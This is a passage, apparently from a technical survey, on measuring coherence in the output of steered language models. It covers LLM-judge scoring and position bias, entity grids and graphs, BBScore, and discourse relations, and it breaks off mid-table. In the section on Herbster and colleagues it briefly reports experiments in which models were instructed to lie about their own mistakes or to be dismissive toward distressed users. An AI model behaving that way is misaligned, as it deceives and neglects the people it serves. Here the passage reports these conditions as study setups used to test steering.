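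The simplest way to get a score is to sample one reply, but a second run may then give a different number. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, avoid this by looking at the judge's 20 most probable next tokens. They keep those that are whole numbers k from 0 to 100 and average them, weighted by probability:

score = Σ k p(k) / Σ p(k)

Suppose the judge gives "80" a probability of 0.5, "85" a probability of 0.3 and "20" a probability of 0.1, and the rest goes to tokens that aren't numbers. The score is the weighted average of the numbers, 67.5/0.9, or 75. A single sampled number would be 20 about one time in nine. The average is repeatable and makes finer distinctions, but it hides how spread out the probabilities are. A judge that splits its probability equally between 0 and 100 gives the same score as one that puts it all on 50. The average also suits only judges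 that answer immediately. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning first, and that text has probably already determined the number, so the token probabilities reveal little about what another run would give.

Oozeer and colleagues use the score to choose the steering strength α. To find the largest α that leaves the text coherent, they start with a range that typically runs from 0.1 to 1,024 and halve it 12 times. At each α they judge 20 answers and reject the setting if more than one answer scores below a threshold, which they set between 30 and 60. This rule is fairly lenient, because a setting that makes the model break down in one answer out of ten on average still has a 39 percent chance of passing (0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹).

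### What the wording measures

Oozeer and colleagues adapted their prompt from Betley and colleagues' research on misaligned models. Its top anchor requires only that the text contain "no signs of confusion", and the judge is not to consider factual correctness. *Persona Vectors in Games* uses the prompt wording from Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Izawa and colleagues use it too. In this wording, the top anchor also requires "no hallucinations", meaning no made-up facts, but the judge is to ignore whether the answer is "correct or logical". No judge can fully follow both instructions, because recognizing a made-up fact involves deciding whether it is correct.

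Other rubrics cover different qualities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale up to 100 for linguistic quality, which includes fluency, logical structure, grammar and relevance. The steering benchmark AxBench, used in the experiments in *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), has separate scores from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the question and presence of the target concept.

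The table applies four of these rubrics to the test answers about the court case. The entries come from a literal reading of the rubrics and are not measured scores.

| Answer | Oozeer and colleagues | Chen and colleagues' wording | Herbster and colleagues | 0-to-2 fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (coherent) | High | High | High | 2 |
| B (loop) | Middling or low | Middling or low | Middling: good grammar, no structure | Depends on whether repetition counts |
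| C (refusal) | High: no confusion | Unclear: did the model understand? | Lower: irrelevant | 2 |
| D (contradiction) | Lower: confused | Unclear: confused, but logic is exempt | Lower: bad logic | 2 |

Answer D's only fault is logical, so a judge told to ignore whether an answer is logical could give it full marks. A false but consistent answer, such as "The court acquitted the firm. The firm thanked the judge. The case ended there", should get full marks from Oozeer and colleagues' judge but might lose some under Chen and colleagues' wording. The prompt that Oozeer and colleagues print mentions "the context of the question" but has no separate place for the question, so a judge that sees only the refusal, "I can't help with that request", can't tell that the request was harmless.

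AxBench combines its three scores a, b and c into a harmonic mean, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), which is 0 if any of them is 0. A fluent refusal with a relevance of 0 therefore gets a combined score of 0. This is reasonable for grading steering, but the combined score is a poor measure of lost capability because successful steering can outweigh damage. On the smaller of two Gemma 2 models, Heyman and Vandeputte raised the combined score from 0.731 with prompting to 0.871 with their best steering method. The separate scores showed that the target concept became stronger but relevance dropped noticeably.

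The length of a rating scale matters less than its wording, but on a short scale the judge can't record small faults. On scales of 0 to 2 or 1 to 5, a slightly awkward answer loses either a whole point or nothing. An average loss of 0.1 may mean that one answer in ten dropped by a point or that one in twenty dropped by two.

### How good is a score of 65?

Language-model judges do detect severe incoherence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and behaviours. As strength increased, judged coherence fell steadily and approached zero, while the target trait typically grew stronger at first and then weakened.

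Smaller drops in coherence are harder to interpret. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), steered texts had average coherence scores of about 52 to 73, with standard deviations of roughly 20 to 27, and the paper describes scores of 60 to 70 as "relatively high". Heyman and Vandeputte compare steering methods at a coherence of 80. Herbster and colleagues accept only settings that keep at least 90 percent of the unsteered model's score, or about 85 in their case. These projects use different judges, questions and models, so their scores have no common standard. An average of 65 could mean a loss of 30 points or no loss, depending on whether the same judge gives the unsteered model 95 or 65.

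Even comparing a steered model's score with the unsteered model's doesn't work if both are near the maximum. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues and used GPT-5 mini to score 100 dialogues from each. On the English dialogues, every model's average coherence was between 2.90 and 2.99 out of 3, although the six ranged from a Llama model with eight billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4. The lowest averages have a standard error of about 0.03, so many of the gaps between models could be due to chance. An intervention could do serious harm without changing the score on material this easy.

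### Do coherence rankings survive a change of language?

Chung and Freienthal were mainly interested in whether judges work equally well in other languages. The models wrote dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same templates as the English ones, which fixed such things as the industry, the customer's problem and the number of messages. Chung and Freienthal then ranked the six models in each language and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

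τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Six models form 15 pairs, and τ measures how consistently two rankings order them. Identical rankings give a τ of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones average about 0. For grammar, readability and fluency, τ was at least 0.70 between any two of the three languages. For coherence, τ was near zero or negative, and the paper concludes that a judge's assessment of coherence doesn't carry over from one language to another.

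Their figures don't support this conclusion well. The main text gives τ as −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, whereas the appendix gives −0.14 and +0.28. The average scores contradict both sets of figures:

| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
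| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

Only one of the 15 pairs of models changes order between any two of these languages, and the top two models are tied in Hungarian. This gives a τ of 0.80 to 0.87, so the rankings are about as stable as those for fluency. Larger changes wouldn't have proved the judge unreliable, because a model may simply write less coherent Estonian than Finnish, and Chung and Freienthal concede that they can't completely rule this out. They also cite a study by Fu and Liu that found an agreement of only about 0.3 (Fleiss' kappa) across 25 languages, which is a separate reason to be cautious about judges outside English.

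Three native speakers also labelled 100 of the Estonian dialogues as coherent or not, with a kappa of 0.385. About 84 percent of the dialogues counted as coherent, and at that rate even a kappa this low corresponds to two annotators agreeing on roughly 83 percent of dialogues. They noted faults that no check of single sentences would find, such as a customer whose name changed halfway through or who wanted to return a product that hadn't arrived. The judge's task was somewhat different, because its rubric ran from 0 to 3 and required a realistic business scenario for full marks.

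### First or second place

Some evaluators show the judge two texts and have it choose the better one. This avoids having to interpret a score such as 65, but the choice may depend on which text comes first. To measure this effect, He and colleagues showed a judge 200 pairs of documents in both orders, mostly from their diffusion models and other small generators. They counted a preference only if the judge chose the same text both times.

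To calibrate a judge with seven billion parameters, researchers first gave it 200 pairs of texts written by people. The judge kept to its choice in 107 pairs when asked about coherence, and in 82 when asked which text seemed more like a single article by a human. Random verdicts would be consistent in about 100 pairs, so this judge was no more consistent than chance on close comparisons.

A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, was reliable when the difference was obvious. It consistently preferred human documents to those from the plain version of He and colleagues' model in 196 pairs, and the reverse in one. But when it compared whole documents from that model with those from a rival diffusion model, it was consistent in only 23 pairs, which split 10 to 13. If the judge had favoured the first text in all the other 177 pairs, an evaluator who always put the same model first would have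 seen that model win 187 to 13 or 190 to 10, depending on which model it was. Small losses of capability produce close comparisons like this.

### Styles that the steering intended

A judge may also lower the score for a style that the steering was meant to produce. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered models to answer in other languages, they had to reword their coherence prompt because it required proper English. Under the original wording, the judge was supposed to score even a flawless French answer near 0.

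Their persona experiments have a less obvious version of the problem. One of the three traits they tested was a tendency to hallucinate, but their coherence prompt reserves the top score for answers without hallucinations. Taken literally, this means that no answer successfully steered toward hallucination can get full marks.

Herbster and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they scored some models without steering them. When they only instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be dismissive towards distressed users, its coherence averaged 88, compared with 94 when they instructed it to be compassionate. A curt answer can be coherent, so some of the six-point difference may be a penalty for tone. But their rubric also counts relevance, and a dismissive reply may be less relevant. The judge evidently didn't score dishonesty as incoherence, since instructing the model to lie about its own mistakes lowered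 its honesty score from 93 to 24 but its coherence only from 95 to 94.

Formatting instructions can have a larger effect. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, asking for a particular format in the prompt, without intervening on the model's internal states, lowered judged coherence from 92.4 to 84.6 for Phi-3-mini and from 90.5 to 81.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Either the judge disliked the formats or the models wrote worse when following them, but the experiment doesn't show which.

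A sensible response is to compare a steered model with the same model prompted to adopt the same style, so that any penalty for the style affects both. Heyman and Vandeputte do something similar by measuring how strongly each method produces a trait at the prompted model's level of coherence. For Llama 3.2 3B, the most common steering method had a trait score of 46.1 at a coherence of 80, but only 28.9 at the prompted model's coherence. Prompting scored 91.5. This comparison measures the loss steering causes beyond any caused by prompting, so measuring the full loss of capability still requires a comparison with the model with neither steering nor prompting.

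### Swapped order, repeated runs and a second judge

Showing the judge each pair of texts in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts removes its preference for one position, but may leave very little data. In the closest comparison by He et al., this method discarded 177 of 200 pairs. They warn against treating the discarded pairs as ties, since a verdict that changes with the order doesn't show that the two texts are equally good.

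Randomizing the order keeps all the data and cancels the position effect on average, but it also makes real preferences look weaker. In another of He and colleagues' whole-document comparisons, the judge gave 35 consistent verdicts, and 28 of them (80 percent) favoured the rival model. If position decides the other 165 pairs, a randomized test would show the rival winning only about 55 percent of the time (0.825 × 0.5 + 0.175 × 0.8).

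Repeated runs reduce the judge's random variation. If n answers each get k scores, the standard error of the average is

√[(σ²answers + σ²judge/k) / n]

where σ_answers is the spread of quality between answers and σ_judge is the variation between runs on one answer. Take spreads of 20 and 8 points. With 100 answers scored once each, the standard error is 2.15 points, and scoring each of them four times reduces it only to 2.04. Spending the same 400 scores on 400 different answers reduces it to 1.08. Repetition is more useful for decisions about single answers, such as whether one falls below a threshold. It does nothing about a consistent penalty for French or for bullet points.

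A second judge can expose that kind of error if its biases differ. In a study by He and colleagues, two judges agreed on the direction of the clearer comparisons. For example, on the first 300 words, the rival diffusion model beat one of the study's own models by 43 to 13 with the smaller judge and by 46 to 18 with the larger. However, both judges belong to the Qwen2.5 family and may well share faults. Chung and Freienthal found similar results across six judges from several families, but those judges had to work out the industry, the customer's problem and other settings from a finished dialogue, so their agreement isn't evidence about coherence scores.

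### Checks that don't depend on the judge

Unlike most researchers, Herbster and colleagues also took measurements that involve no judge. They gave models malicious instructions to hide their own mistakes or to be dismissive, and used steering to try to restore honesty or compassion. They ran the experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated them on Qwen3.6-27B, using 112 test scenarios for honesty and 40 for compassion. GPT-oss-120B, a reasoning model, judged each answer separately for the trait and for coherence.

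They compared three ways of steering. The usual method adds the same vector at every token. The other two first calculate a token's projection, which is how far its hidden state points in the desired direction, and change the state only if the projection is below a threshold. The target method moves all such states to one fixed projection, while the mirror method moves each state as far above the threshold as it was below, or further at higher strengths. For example, with a threshold of 0, the basic mirror method moves a projection of −3 to 3 and one of −0.1 to 0.1, while the target method with a target of 5 moves both to 5. Both methods leave a projection of 2 unchanged.

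The table gives results for Llama at the selected settings. Without steering, the maliciously instructed model scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion. Llama's MMLU accuracy without any intervention was 82.2 percent.

| Trait | Steering method | Trait score | Coherence | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Same vector everywhere | 75 | 89 | −13 |
| Honesty | Target | 77 | 87 | −16 |
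| Honesty | Mirror | 62 | 89 | −3 |
| Compassion | Same vector everywhere | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| Compassion | Target | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| Compassion | Mirror | 71 | 95 | 0 |

The coherence scores are high partly because Herbster and colleagues rejected any setting that lost more than a tenth of the unsteered score. For honesty, the target and mirror methods differ by two points in coherence but by 13 points in how much they reduce MMLU accuracy. This doesn't necessarily mean the judge was wrong, because it scored answers to the honesty scenarios and not to exam questions. In Llama, neutral text such as an exam question often falls below the honesty threshold, so the target method applies strong steering to text that needs no correction.

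In one of their three main checks on the judge, Herbster and colleagues used sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to measure how similar the steered answers were in meaning to those of the properly instructed model. Similarity peaked around layers 23 to 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion, close to the layers where steering was most effective according to the judge's scores. This is good evidence that steering changed what the answers said, but an answer can resemble a good one in meaning and still be badly put together.

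They also calculated the log-perplexity of the first 50 tokens of each answer under the unsteered model. They gave that model the honest or compassionate instruction to raise the probability it assigned to the intended behaviour and so reduce the penalty for it. On Llama, the target and mirror methods had their lowest log-perplexity near the selected strengths, but when the same honesty vector was added everywhere, log-perplexity rose with strength. The support was weaker on Qwen, where log-perplexity under the two selective methods stayed well above that of the properly instructed model. Measuring only the first 50 tokens also misses answers that start well and fall into a loop later.

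The third check was a tournament in which the judge chose between pairs of answers produced at different strengths. The resulting ranking closely matched the one from the separate scores, which shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the scoring format. But the same model did the judging in both cases, so any bias it has would affect both rankings.

Coherence scores did not always reflect increases in repetition. Herbster and colleagues had the steered model converse with an unsteered copy of itself that played the user, then counted the sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and the four-word sequences that had already occurred. Over five turns of honesty steering, all three methods had coherence scores close to the honest model's, but adding the same vector everywhere produced the most repetition, while the mirror method stayed near the honest model's level. Over ten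 turns of compassion steering, adding the same vector everywhere raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply from about 4 to 18 percent and also lowered the judge's coherence scores.

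## Entity grids: following who and what a text is about

A judge's coherence score depends on the prompt and the model used as the judge. Long before language models could rate texts, computational linguists measured coherence by listing the people and things a text mentions and checking whether neighbouring sentences share them. This calculation gives the same result every time and is simple enough to do by hand for a short text, but it also gives high scores to some of the worst texts a damaged model can write.

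### Centering theory

The idea goes back to centering theory. Grosz, Joshi and Weinstein (1995), in *Centering*, compare two short passages that give the same facts about a man named John who goes to a music store to buy a piano. The first is about John throughout, while the second alternates between John and the store. The first reads as more coherent, and they conjecture that this is because readers have less to work out.

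In the theory, every sentence has a set of forward-looking centers, the entities it mentions, ranked by prominence. Every sentence after the first also has one backward-looking center, the highest-ranked entity from the previous sentence that the current sentence mentions again. A text is more coherent if its backward-looking center tends to stay the same.

The choice between a pronoun and a name also matters. In another of their examples, Terry phones Tony at six in the morning, and the next sentence says that "he" was sick and furious at being woken. The text has focused on Terry until then, so readers first take "he" to be Terry and have to correct themselves. Using Tony's name avoids the problem.

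If subjects are ranked above objects, the theory implies that two of the defective test answers about the court case, B (the loop) and D (the contradiction), are smoother than A, the accurate one. In A, the backward-looking center shifts from the firm in the second sentence to the ruling in the third. In B and D, it is the firm in both sentences. Grosz and colleagues meant the theory to cover only local coherence, from one sentence to the next, and they attribute the coherence of a whole discourse to the speaker's purposes.

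### Building an entity grid

Turning the theory into a score requires many choices, such as how to rank entities and what counts as one utterance, and these choices change the predictions. Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, left most of them to a learning algorithm. Their method has four steps.

1. List the entities. A coreference tool, which finds expressions that refer to the same thing, can put "Microsoft Corp." and "the company" in one column. A cruder method treats two nouns as the same entity only if they are identical.
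2. For each sentence, mark each entity as subject (S), object (O), present in another role (X) or absent (–). If an entity occurs twice in a sentence, the higher role counts.
3. Read down each column and count the transitions, which are the sequences of marks in neighbouring sentences. Divide each count by the total number of transitions.
4. Give these proportions to a ranker, a program that learns from pairs of texts in which one is known to be more coherent.

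Here is the grid for answer A, "The court fined the firm. The firm appealed the ruling. The ruling was overturned."

| Sentence | Court | Firm | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | – |
| 2 | – | S | O |
| 3 | – | – | S |

Each column has two transitions of length two, so there are six in all. S– and OS each make up 2/6 of them, and –O and –– each make up 1/6. (Barzilay and Lapata record the underlying role in passive sentences, which would make "ruling" an object in the third sentence and replace one OS with OO.)

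With four marks there are 16 possible transitions of length two, so a text becomes a list Φ of 16 proportions. The ranker learns a weight for each one, and the weights w should satisfy

w · Φ(more coherent text) > w · Φ(less coherent text)

for as many training pairs as possible. No transition is good or bad in itself until the ranker has seen examples.

In answer D, "The court fined the firm. The firm appealed the ruling. So the firm never appealed", six different transitions occur once each: S–, ––, OS, SS, –O and O–. Subtracting its proportions from those of answer A leaves only four terms, so the ranker scores A above D only if

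w(S–) + w(OS) > w(SS) + w(O–)

This condition does not depend on the word "never". If D ended with "Then the firm waited" instead, the contradiction would be gone but the grid would be the same. No ranker could learn to separate the two versions, because it would receive identical numbers for both.

### The entity graph

Guinaudeau and Strube (2013), in *Graph-based Local Coherence Modeling*, removed the need for training. They draw an arrow from each sentence to every later sentence that shares an entity with it. The number of arrows leaving a sentence is its out-degree, and the coherence score is the average out-degree over the N sentences:

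score = (1/N) Σ w(i, k), summed over all pairs of sentences with i before k

In the simplest version, w(i, k) is 1 if sentences i and k share an entity and 0 otherwise. A second version counts the shared entities. A third multiplies each shared entity's weights in the two sentences (3 for a subject, 2 for an object, 1 for anything else) and adds up the products. In any version, w(i, k) can be divided by the distance k − i so that links between distant sentences count for less.

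In answer A, the first two sentences share the firm and the last two share the ruling, which gives two arrows and a score of 2/3, or 0.67. In the loop, every sentence shares an entity with every other, which gives three arrows and a score of 1. The table shows the results of applying each version by hand to the four test answers, not figures from Guinaudeau and Strube's experiments.

| Version | A (coherent) | B (loop) | C (refusal) | D (contradiction) |
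|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared entity | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Any shared entity, divided by distance | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Number of shared entities | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Grammatical roles | 4.00 | 13.00 | 0 | 7.00 |

Every version ranks both defective answers above the accurate one. Dividing by distance halves the loop's lead over answer A, but counting the shared entities or weighting them by grammatical role makes that lead much larger. The refusal scores 0 only because it is a single sentence, with no other sentence to link to.

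The simplest version also ignores the order of the sentences, since moving them around doesn't change which ones share an entity. "The court fined the firm. The ruling was overturned. The firm appealed the ruling" still scores 0.67. Dividing each link by the distance between its sentences makes the score partly sensitive to order. The two sentences about the firm are now two places apart, so their link counts for a half and the score drops to 0.50. But reversing a text leaves all the distances unchanged, so answer A in reverse order still scores 0.67.

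The score also depends on the length of the text. If all N sentences share an entity, the simplest score is (N − 1)/2, so a loop of 10 sentences scores 4.5 and a loop of 20 scores 9.5. An intervention that shortens a model's answers can therefore lower the score even if the answers are just as coherent.

Petersen, Lioma and colleagues (2015), in *Entropy and Graph Based Modelling of Document Coherence using Discourse Entities*, assume that a text drifts off its topic when it keeps introducing new entities. One of their scores is the reciprocal of the entropy of the entities, so it is high when a text keeps to a few of them. This score also ranks the texts in the wrong order, giving the accurate answer 0.66, the contradiction 0.73 and the loop 1.00 before normalization, which doesn't affect the order.

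### The shuffling test

Researchers have mostly validated these models with the shuffling test. They shuffle the sentences of a well-written text and check whether the model scores the original higher than the shuffled version. Guessing would be right half the time. The test is popular because it needs no human ratings, and one article can supply 20 or more pairs of original and shuffled texts.

Barzilay and Lapata trained their models on 100 news reports about earthquakes and 100 official reports on aviation accidents. Their full model picked the original in 87.2 percent of the earthquake pairs and 90.4 percent of the accident pairs. They ran the coreference tool before shuffling, because its accuracy on shuffled text is close to random. An evaluator with a damaged text from a steered model has no undamaged original to run the tool on.

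The accuracy also depended on the kind of text. A ranker trained on texts about earthquakes and tested on texts about accidents was right only 67.0 percent of the time, and the reverse gave 69.7 percent. Barzilay and Lapata suggest that transitions reflect style and genre as well as coherence. Their readability experiment supports this, since adding grid features to an existing system raised its accuracy from 78.6 to 88.8 percent in telling *Encyclopedia Britannica* articles from the children's versions. A model steered towards simpler language could therefore get a different grid score without becoming more or less coherent.

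A high score on the shuffling test proves little about coherence in general. Shuffling changes only the order of the sentences, each of which is still good on its own, while damaged models fail in other ways. The loop in answer B, for example, reads the same after shuffling.

In Guinaudeau and Strube's results, doing better on the shuffling test went with agreeing less with people. Without distance, the entity graph gives every ordering the same score, so it cannot pass the test. But on pairs of summaries that people had rated for coherence, its rankings matched theirs 80 percent of the time. Adding distance allowed the graph to pass the shuffling test with 83 percent accuracy but reduced its agreement on the summaries to 65 percent. Guinaudeau and Strube attribute this drop to the more coherent summaries, which tended to have more and shorter sentences. The score without distance can rise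 with the number of sentences, so part of the 80 percent may come from counting sentences.

### Human ratings

Barzilay and Lapata recruited 177 volunteers to rate summaries by five summarization systems and by human writers on a scale from 1 to 7. Each summary received about 23 ratings. One volunteer's ratings had an average correlation of 0.77 with the mean of the others', so the volunteers largely agreed. The best grid model ordered 83.8 percent of 80 test pairs correctly. It simply matched identical nouns, because using the coreference tool, which was trained on well-formed human writing, reduced accuracy to 80.0 percent.

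A simpler measure, which represents each sentence as a vector of word meanings and averages the similarity between neighbouring sentences, did no better than chance on the same pairs. Its accuracy was 52.5 percent, compared with more than 80 percent on the shuffling test. Barzilay and Lapata noticed that the poor summaries often repeated themselves, which makes neighbouring sentences look closely related. A text that repeated one sentence over and over would get the highest possible similarity, 1. A trained grid can in principle avoid this mistake, because a ranker trained on enough repetitive texts marked as bad can learn low weights for SS and OO. The entity graph can't avoid it, because it always treats links between sentences as a sign of coherence.

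The summary test is still rather easy. Barzilay and Lapata added human-written summaries and assumed they were fully coherent, so a model could do well on many pairs just by recognizing which summary a person wrote.

In *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, Lai and Tetreault (2018) built a harder test from ordinary writing, the Grammarly Corpus of Discourse Coherence (GCDC). It has 1,200 texts of 100 to 300 words from each of four sources: answers on the Yahoo Answers forum, emails from Hillary Clinton's office, emails from Enron, and Yelp reviews. Three experienced annotators rated the coherence of each text as low, medium or high, with instructions to ignore grammar and spelling as far as possible. Five crowdworkers rated each text separately.

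The experts often disagreed, with a weighted kappa that ranged from 0.18 on the Yelp reviews to 0.39 on the Yahoo answers. The crowdworkers agreed even less, with a kappa from 0.06 to 0.16, so Lai and Tetreault used the experts' ratings for their main evaluation. They held out 200 texts from each source for testing and compared each model's scores with the average of the three expert ratings. They also ran the shuffling test on the highly coherent texts. The table gives the accuracy on the shuffling test and, in the other columns, Spearman's correlation with the experts' ratings.

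| Source | Grid, shuffling test | Grid | Entity graph | Readability formula | Sentence-averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 55.9% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Clinton | 78.2% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Enron | 77.4% | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Yelp | 62.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

On the Clinton emails, the grid passed the shuffling test 78 percent of the time, but its correlation with the experts' ratings was only 0.15. On three of the four sources it did worse than the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which uses only the number of syllables per word and words per sentence. When Lai and Tetreault used the models to predict the labels low, medium and high, the grid was right for 38 to 46 percent of the texts. Always choosing the most common label would have been more accurate on every source except the Enron emails.

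A small neural network did much better on the same texts, so disagreement among the experts doesn't explain these results, though it does limit how high any correlation can go. The network turns each sentence into a vector and averages the vectors, so it ignores the order of the sentences. It would fail the shuffling test completely, yet it was among the best predictors of human ratings. Lai and Tetreault recommend that researchers stop relying on the shuffling test.

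They attribute the grid's poor results partly to sparse grids. People writing emails and reviews seldom repeat the same noun from one sentence to the next, so most cells are empty and there are few transitions to learn from. A better coreference tool raised the grid's accuracy on the three labels by 1 to 5 percentage points, but on the Clinton and Yelp texts it was still less accurate than always guessing the most common label.

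People wrote all the GCDC texts, and even the least coherent of them are probably far better than the output of a strongly steered model. A grid might agree more closely with human ratings on texts ranging from good prose to gibberish, because those are easy to tell apart. The GCDC correlations are a better guide to how well a grid would measure mild damage.

### Neural grids, DiscoScore and BBScore

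Later researchers kept the grid but replaced the counting. In the neural grid of Nguyen and Joty, each mark becomes a learned vector, and filters sliding down the columns detect patterns that can be longer than two or three sentences. *Coherence Modeling of Asynchronous Conversations* (Mohiuddin, Joty and Nguyen, 2018) also attached the word to its role, so that "Obama" as a subject and "Obama" as an object have separate vectors. This improved results by up to 4.2 points on newspaper articles with shuffled sentences and by up to 5.2 on articles with reversed sentences. On GCDC, the original neural grid had correlations of 0.10 to 0.26 with the experts' ratings, somewhat better than the plain grid on three of the sources but well below the sentence-averaging network. Other extensions replaced the grammatical roles with roles in discourse relations.

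*DiscoScore* (Zhao, Strube and Eger, 2022) returns to centering theory and uses BERT, an early Transformer language model, to track what a text focuses on. The paper compares 16 metrics on summaries and translations. Most of the BERT-based metrics correlated much worse with human coherence ratings than discourse metrics from about ten years earlier. Entity-based measures can therefore do at least as well as metrics that use a language model but don't measure how sentences connect. Those metrics are a weak baseline, though, and the GCDC results suggest that the older methods are not accurate in absolute terms.

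BBScore doesn't use entities at all. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BBScore*, treat a text as a path through space, with each sentence as a point. They assume that a coherent text starts and ends near its main idea and strays only moderately in between. The mathematical model for this is a Brownian bridge, a random path with a fixed start a and a fixed end b. For a text of length T, the expected position and the variance at time t are

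expected position = a + (t/T)(b − a)

variance = σ² t(T − t)/T

The path can vary most in the middle, where t = T/2, and not at all at the ends. The score depends on how far the sentences lie from their expected positions, and lower scores are supposed to mean better coherence. If identical sentences get identical points, a text that repeats one sentence never leaves its starting point, so its distance from the expected path is zero.

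Sheng and colleagues tested BBScore on Wikipedia articles about cities. When they shuffled single sentences, BBScore was right in 83.4 percent of pairs and the entity grid in 85.7 percent. When they shuffled blocks of ten sentences, which keeps most neighbours together, BBScore fell only to 78.7 percent, but the grid fell to 64.7 percent. They left a direct comparison with human ratings to future work, but they did train a classifier on BBScores to predict the three GCDC labels. It was right for 41.5 to 49.3 percent of the test texts, and on the Clinton and Yelp texts it again did worse than always guessing the most common label.

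Another experiment by Sheng and colleagues is more relevant to damaged models. They had six language models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B, continue the opening sentences of each section of the articles, then checked whether the scores were higher for the human original. The entity grid did worse than chance for five of the six models, and for Llama 2 13B it was right in only 22.9 percent of pairs. Random guessing would be right in about 50 percent, so the grid was systematically scoring the machine's version as more coherent than the human one. The machine texts may have repeated the same entities more often, but the researchers didn't check this.

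### Damage that a grid catches and damage that it rewards

Of the kinds of damage that interventions cause, a grid is best suited to catching topic drift. A text that jumps from a fined firm to penguins to a bicycle chain has no shared entities, so its entity-graph score is 0, compared with 0.67 for answer A. A grid can also show when a text stops referring consistently to the same person or thing. If a customer's name changes halfway through, as in one of Chung and Freienthal's Estonian dialogues, one column stops, another begins, and links across the change disappear.

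Both signs produce false alarms, so an empty grid is at most a reason to look at the text. "The court fined the firm. The ruling was overturned" is clear, because readers understand that the ruling is the one that imposed the fine. But the two sentences have no noun in common, so the score is 0. Lai and Tetreault found that many incoherent Yahoo answers wandered off topic, yet the grid's correlation with the experts on those answers was only 0.11.

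Loops are a more serious problem because they raise the score when it should fall. If an unchanged model writes answer A, which scores 0.67, and the changed model writes answer B, which scores 1.00, the paired comparison gives a capability cost of −0.33, which would count as an improvement. Steering towards a topic could have a similar effect without any loop. A model that mentions horses in every sentence, whatever the question, links all its sentences to one another and gets the highest possible score on the simplest version of the graph.

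An evaluator using the entity graph should therefore cut both models' answers to the same number of sentences, leave out one-sentence answers such as short refusals, and check for repetition separately. Bigram entropy would detect the loop but not the contradiction, which scores higher than the accurate answer on both measures.

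## Discourse relations: how sentences are logically linked

An entity grid can't detect the contradiction in answer D because it doesn't represent how the sentences are logically linked. The third sentence begins with "So", which introduces a result, but an appeal can't result in the firm never having appealed. Finding a fault like this requires a measure that covers discourse relations, the logical or rhetorical links between pieces of text, such as cause, contrast or example.

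A relation is explicit if a connective marks it and implicit if readers have to infer it. *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (Ju, Wu et al., 2025) gives a causal example of each. "I bought it because it was funny" is explicit because it contains the connective "because". In the implicit example, a speaker says they aren't hungry and then that it's hard to think about food. The cause is just as clear, but no connective marks it. Discourse parsers, which are programs that label both kinds automatically, are much better at the explicit kind.

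### Two labelling schemes

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) is a collection of 2,159 *Wall Street Journal* articles with hand-labelled relations, and its labelling scheme has the same name. Each relation connects two spans of text, called arguments. If there is a connective, the span attached to it is Arg2 and the other is Arg1. Where neighbouring sentences have no connective between them, annotators infer the relation. The four broad classes are Temporal, Contingency (such as cause), Comparison (such as contrast) and Expansion (such as examples and further detail). Two more labels cover neighbouring sentences that share only an entity (EntRel) or have no relation (NoRel).

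Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) represents a text as a tree whose leaves are short units, mostly clauses. Neighbouring units combine into larger spans, which combine in turn until one span covers the whole text. In many relations one span, the nucleus, is more important than the other, the satellite.

Here is a plausible labelling of answer A, "The court fined the firm. The firm appealed the ruling. The ruling was overturned."

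| Scheme | First link | Second link |
|---|---|---|
| PDTB | Sentences 1 and 2: implicit Contingency | Sentences 2 and 3: implicit Temporal |
| RST | Sentences 2 and 3: Temporal, with 3 as the nucleus | Sentence 1 and the pair 2–3: Background, with the pair as the nucleus |

Another annotator could reasonably call the link between the appeal and its outcome causal. The difference between the schemes matters more in longer texts. *The Impact of Deep Hierarchical Discourse Structures* (Feng, Lin and Hirst, 2014) labels a three-sentence news item about the dollar in both schemes. The opening sentence has only an EntRel link to the next one in PDTB, but in RST it is background to everything that follows.

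### Turning relations into a score

Lin, Ng and Kan (2011), in *Automatically Evaluating Text Coherence Using Discourse Relations*, first tried learning which sequences of relations, such as Comparison then Contingency, are typical of coherent texts. The results were very poor because a short text has too few relations to learn from. The sequence also doesn't record the order of each relation's arguments, so swapping two contrasting sentences can make a text incoherent while the label stays Comparison.

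Their solution was the discourse-role matrix. It resembles an entity grid, but its columns are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and each cell lists the relations and arguments in which the word occurs. With the PDTB labels above, answer A has this matrix:

| Sentence | Court | Fine | Firm | Appeal | Ruling | Overturn |
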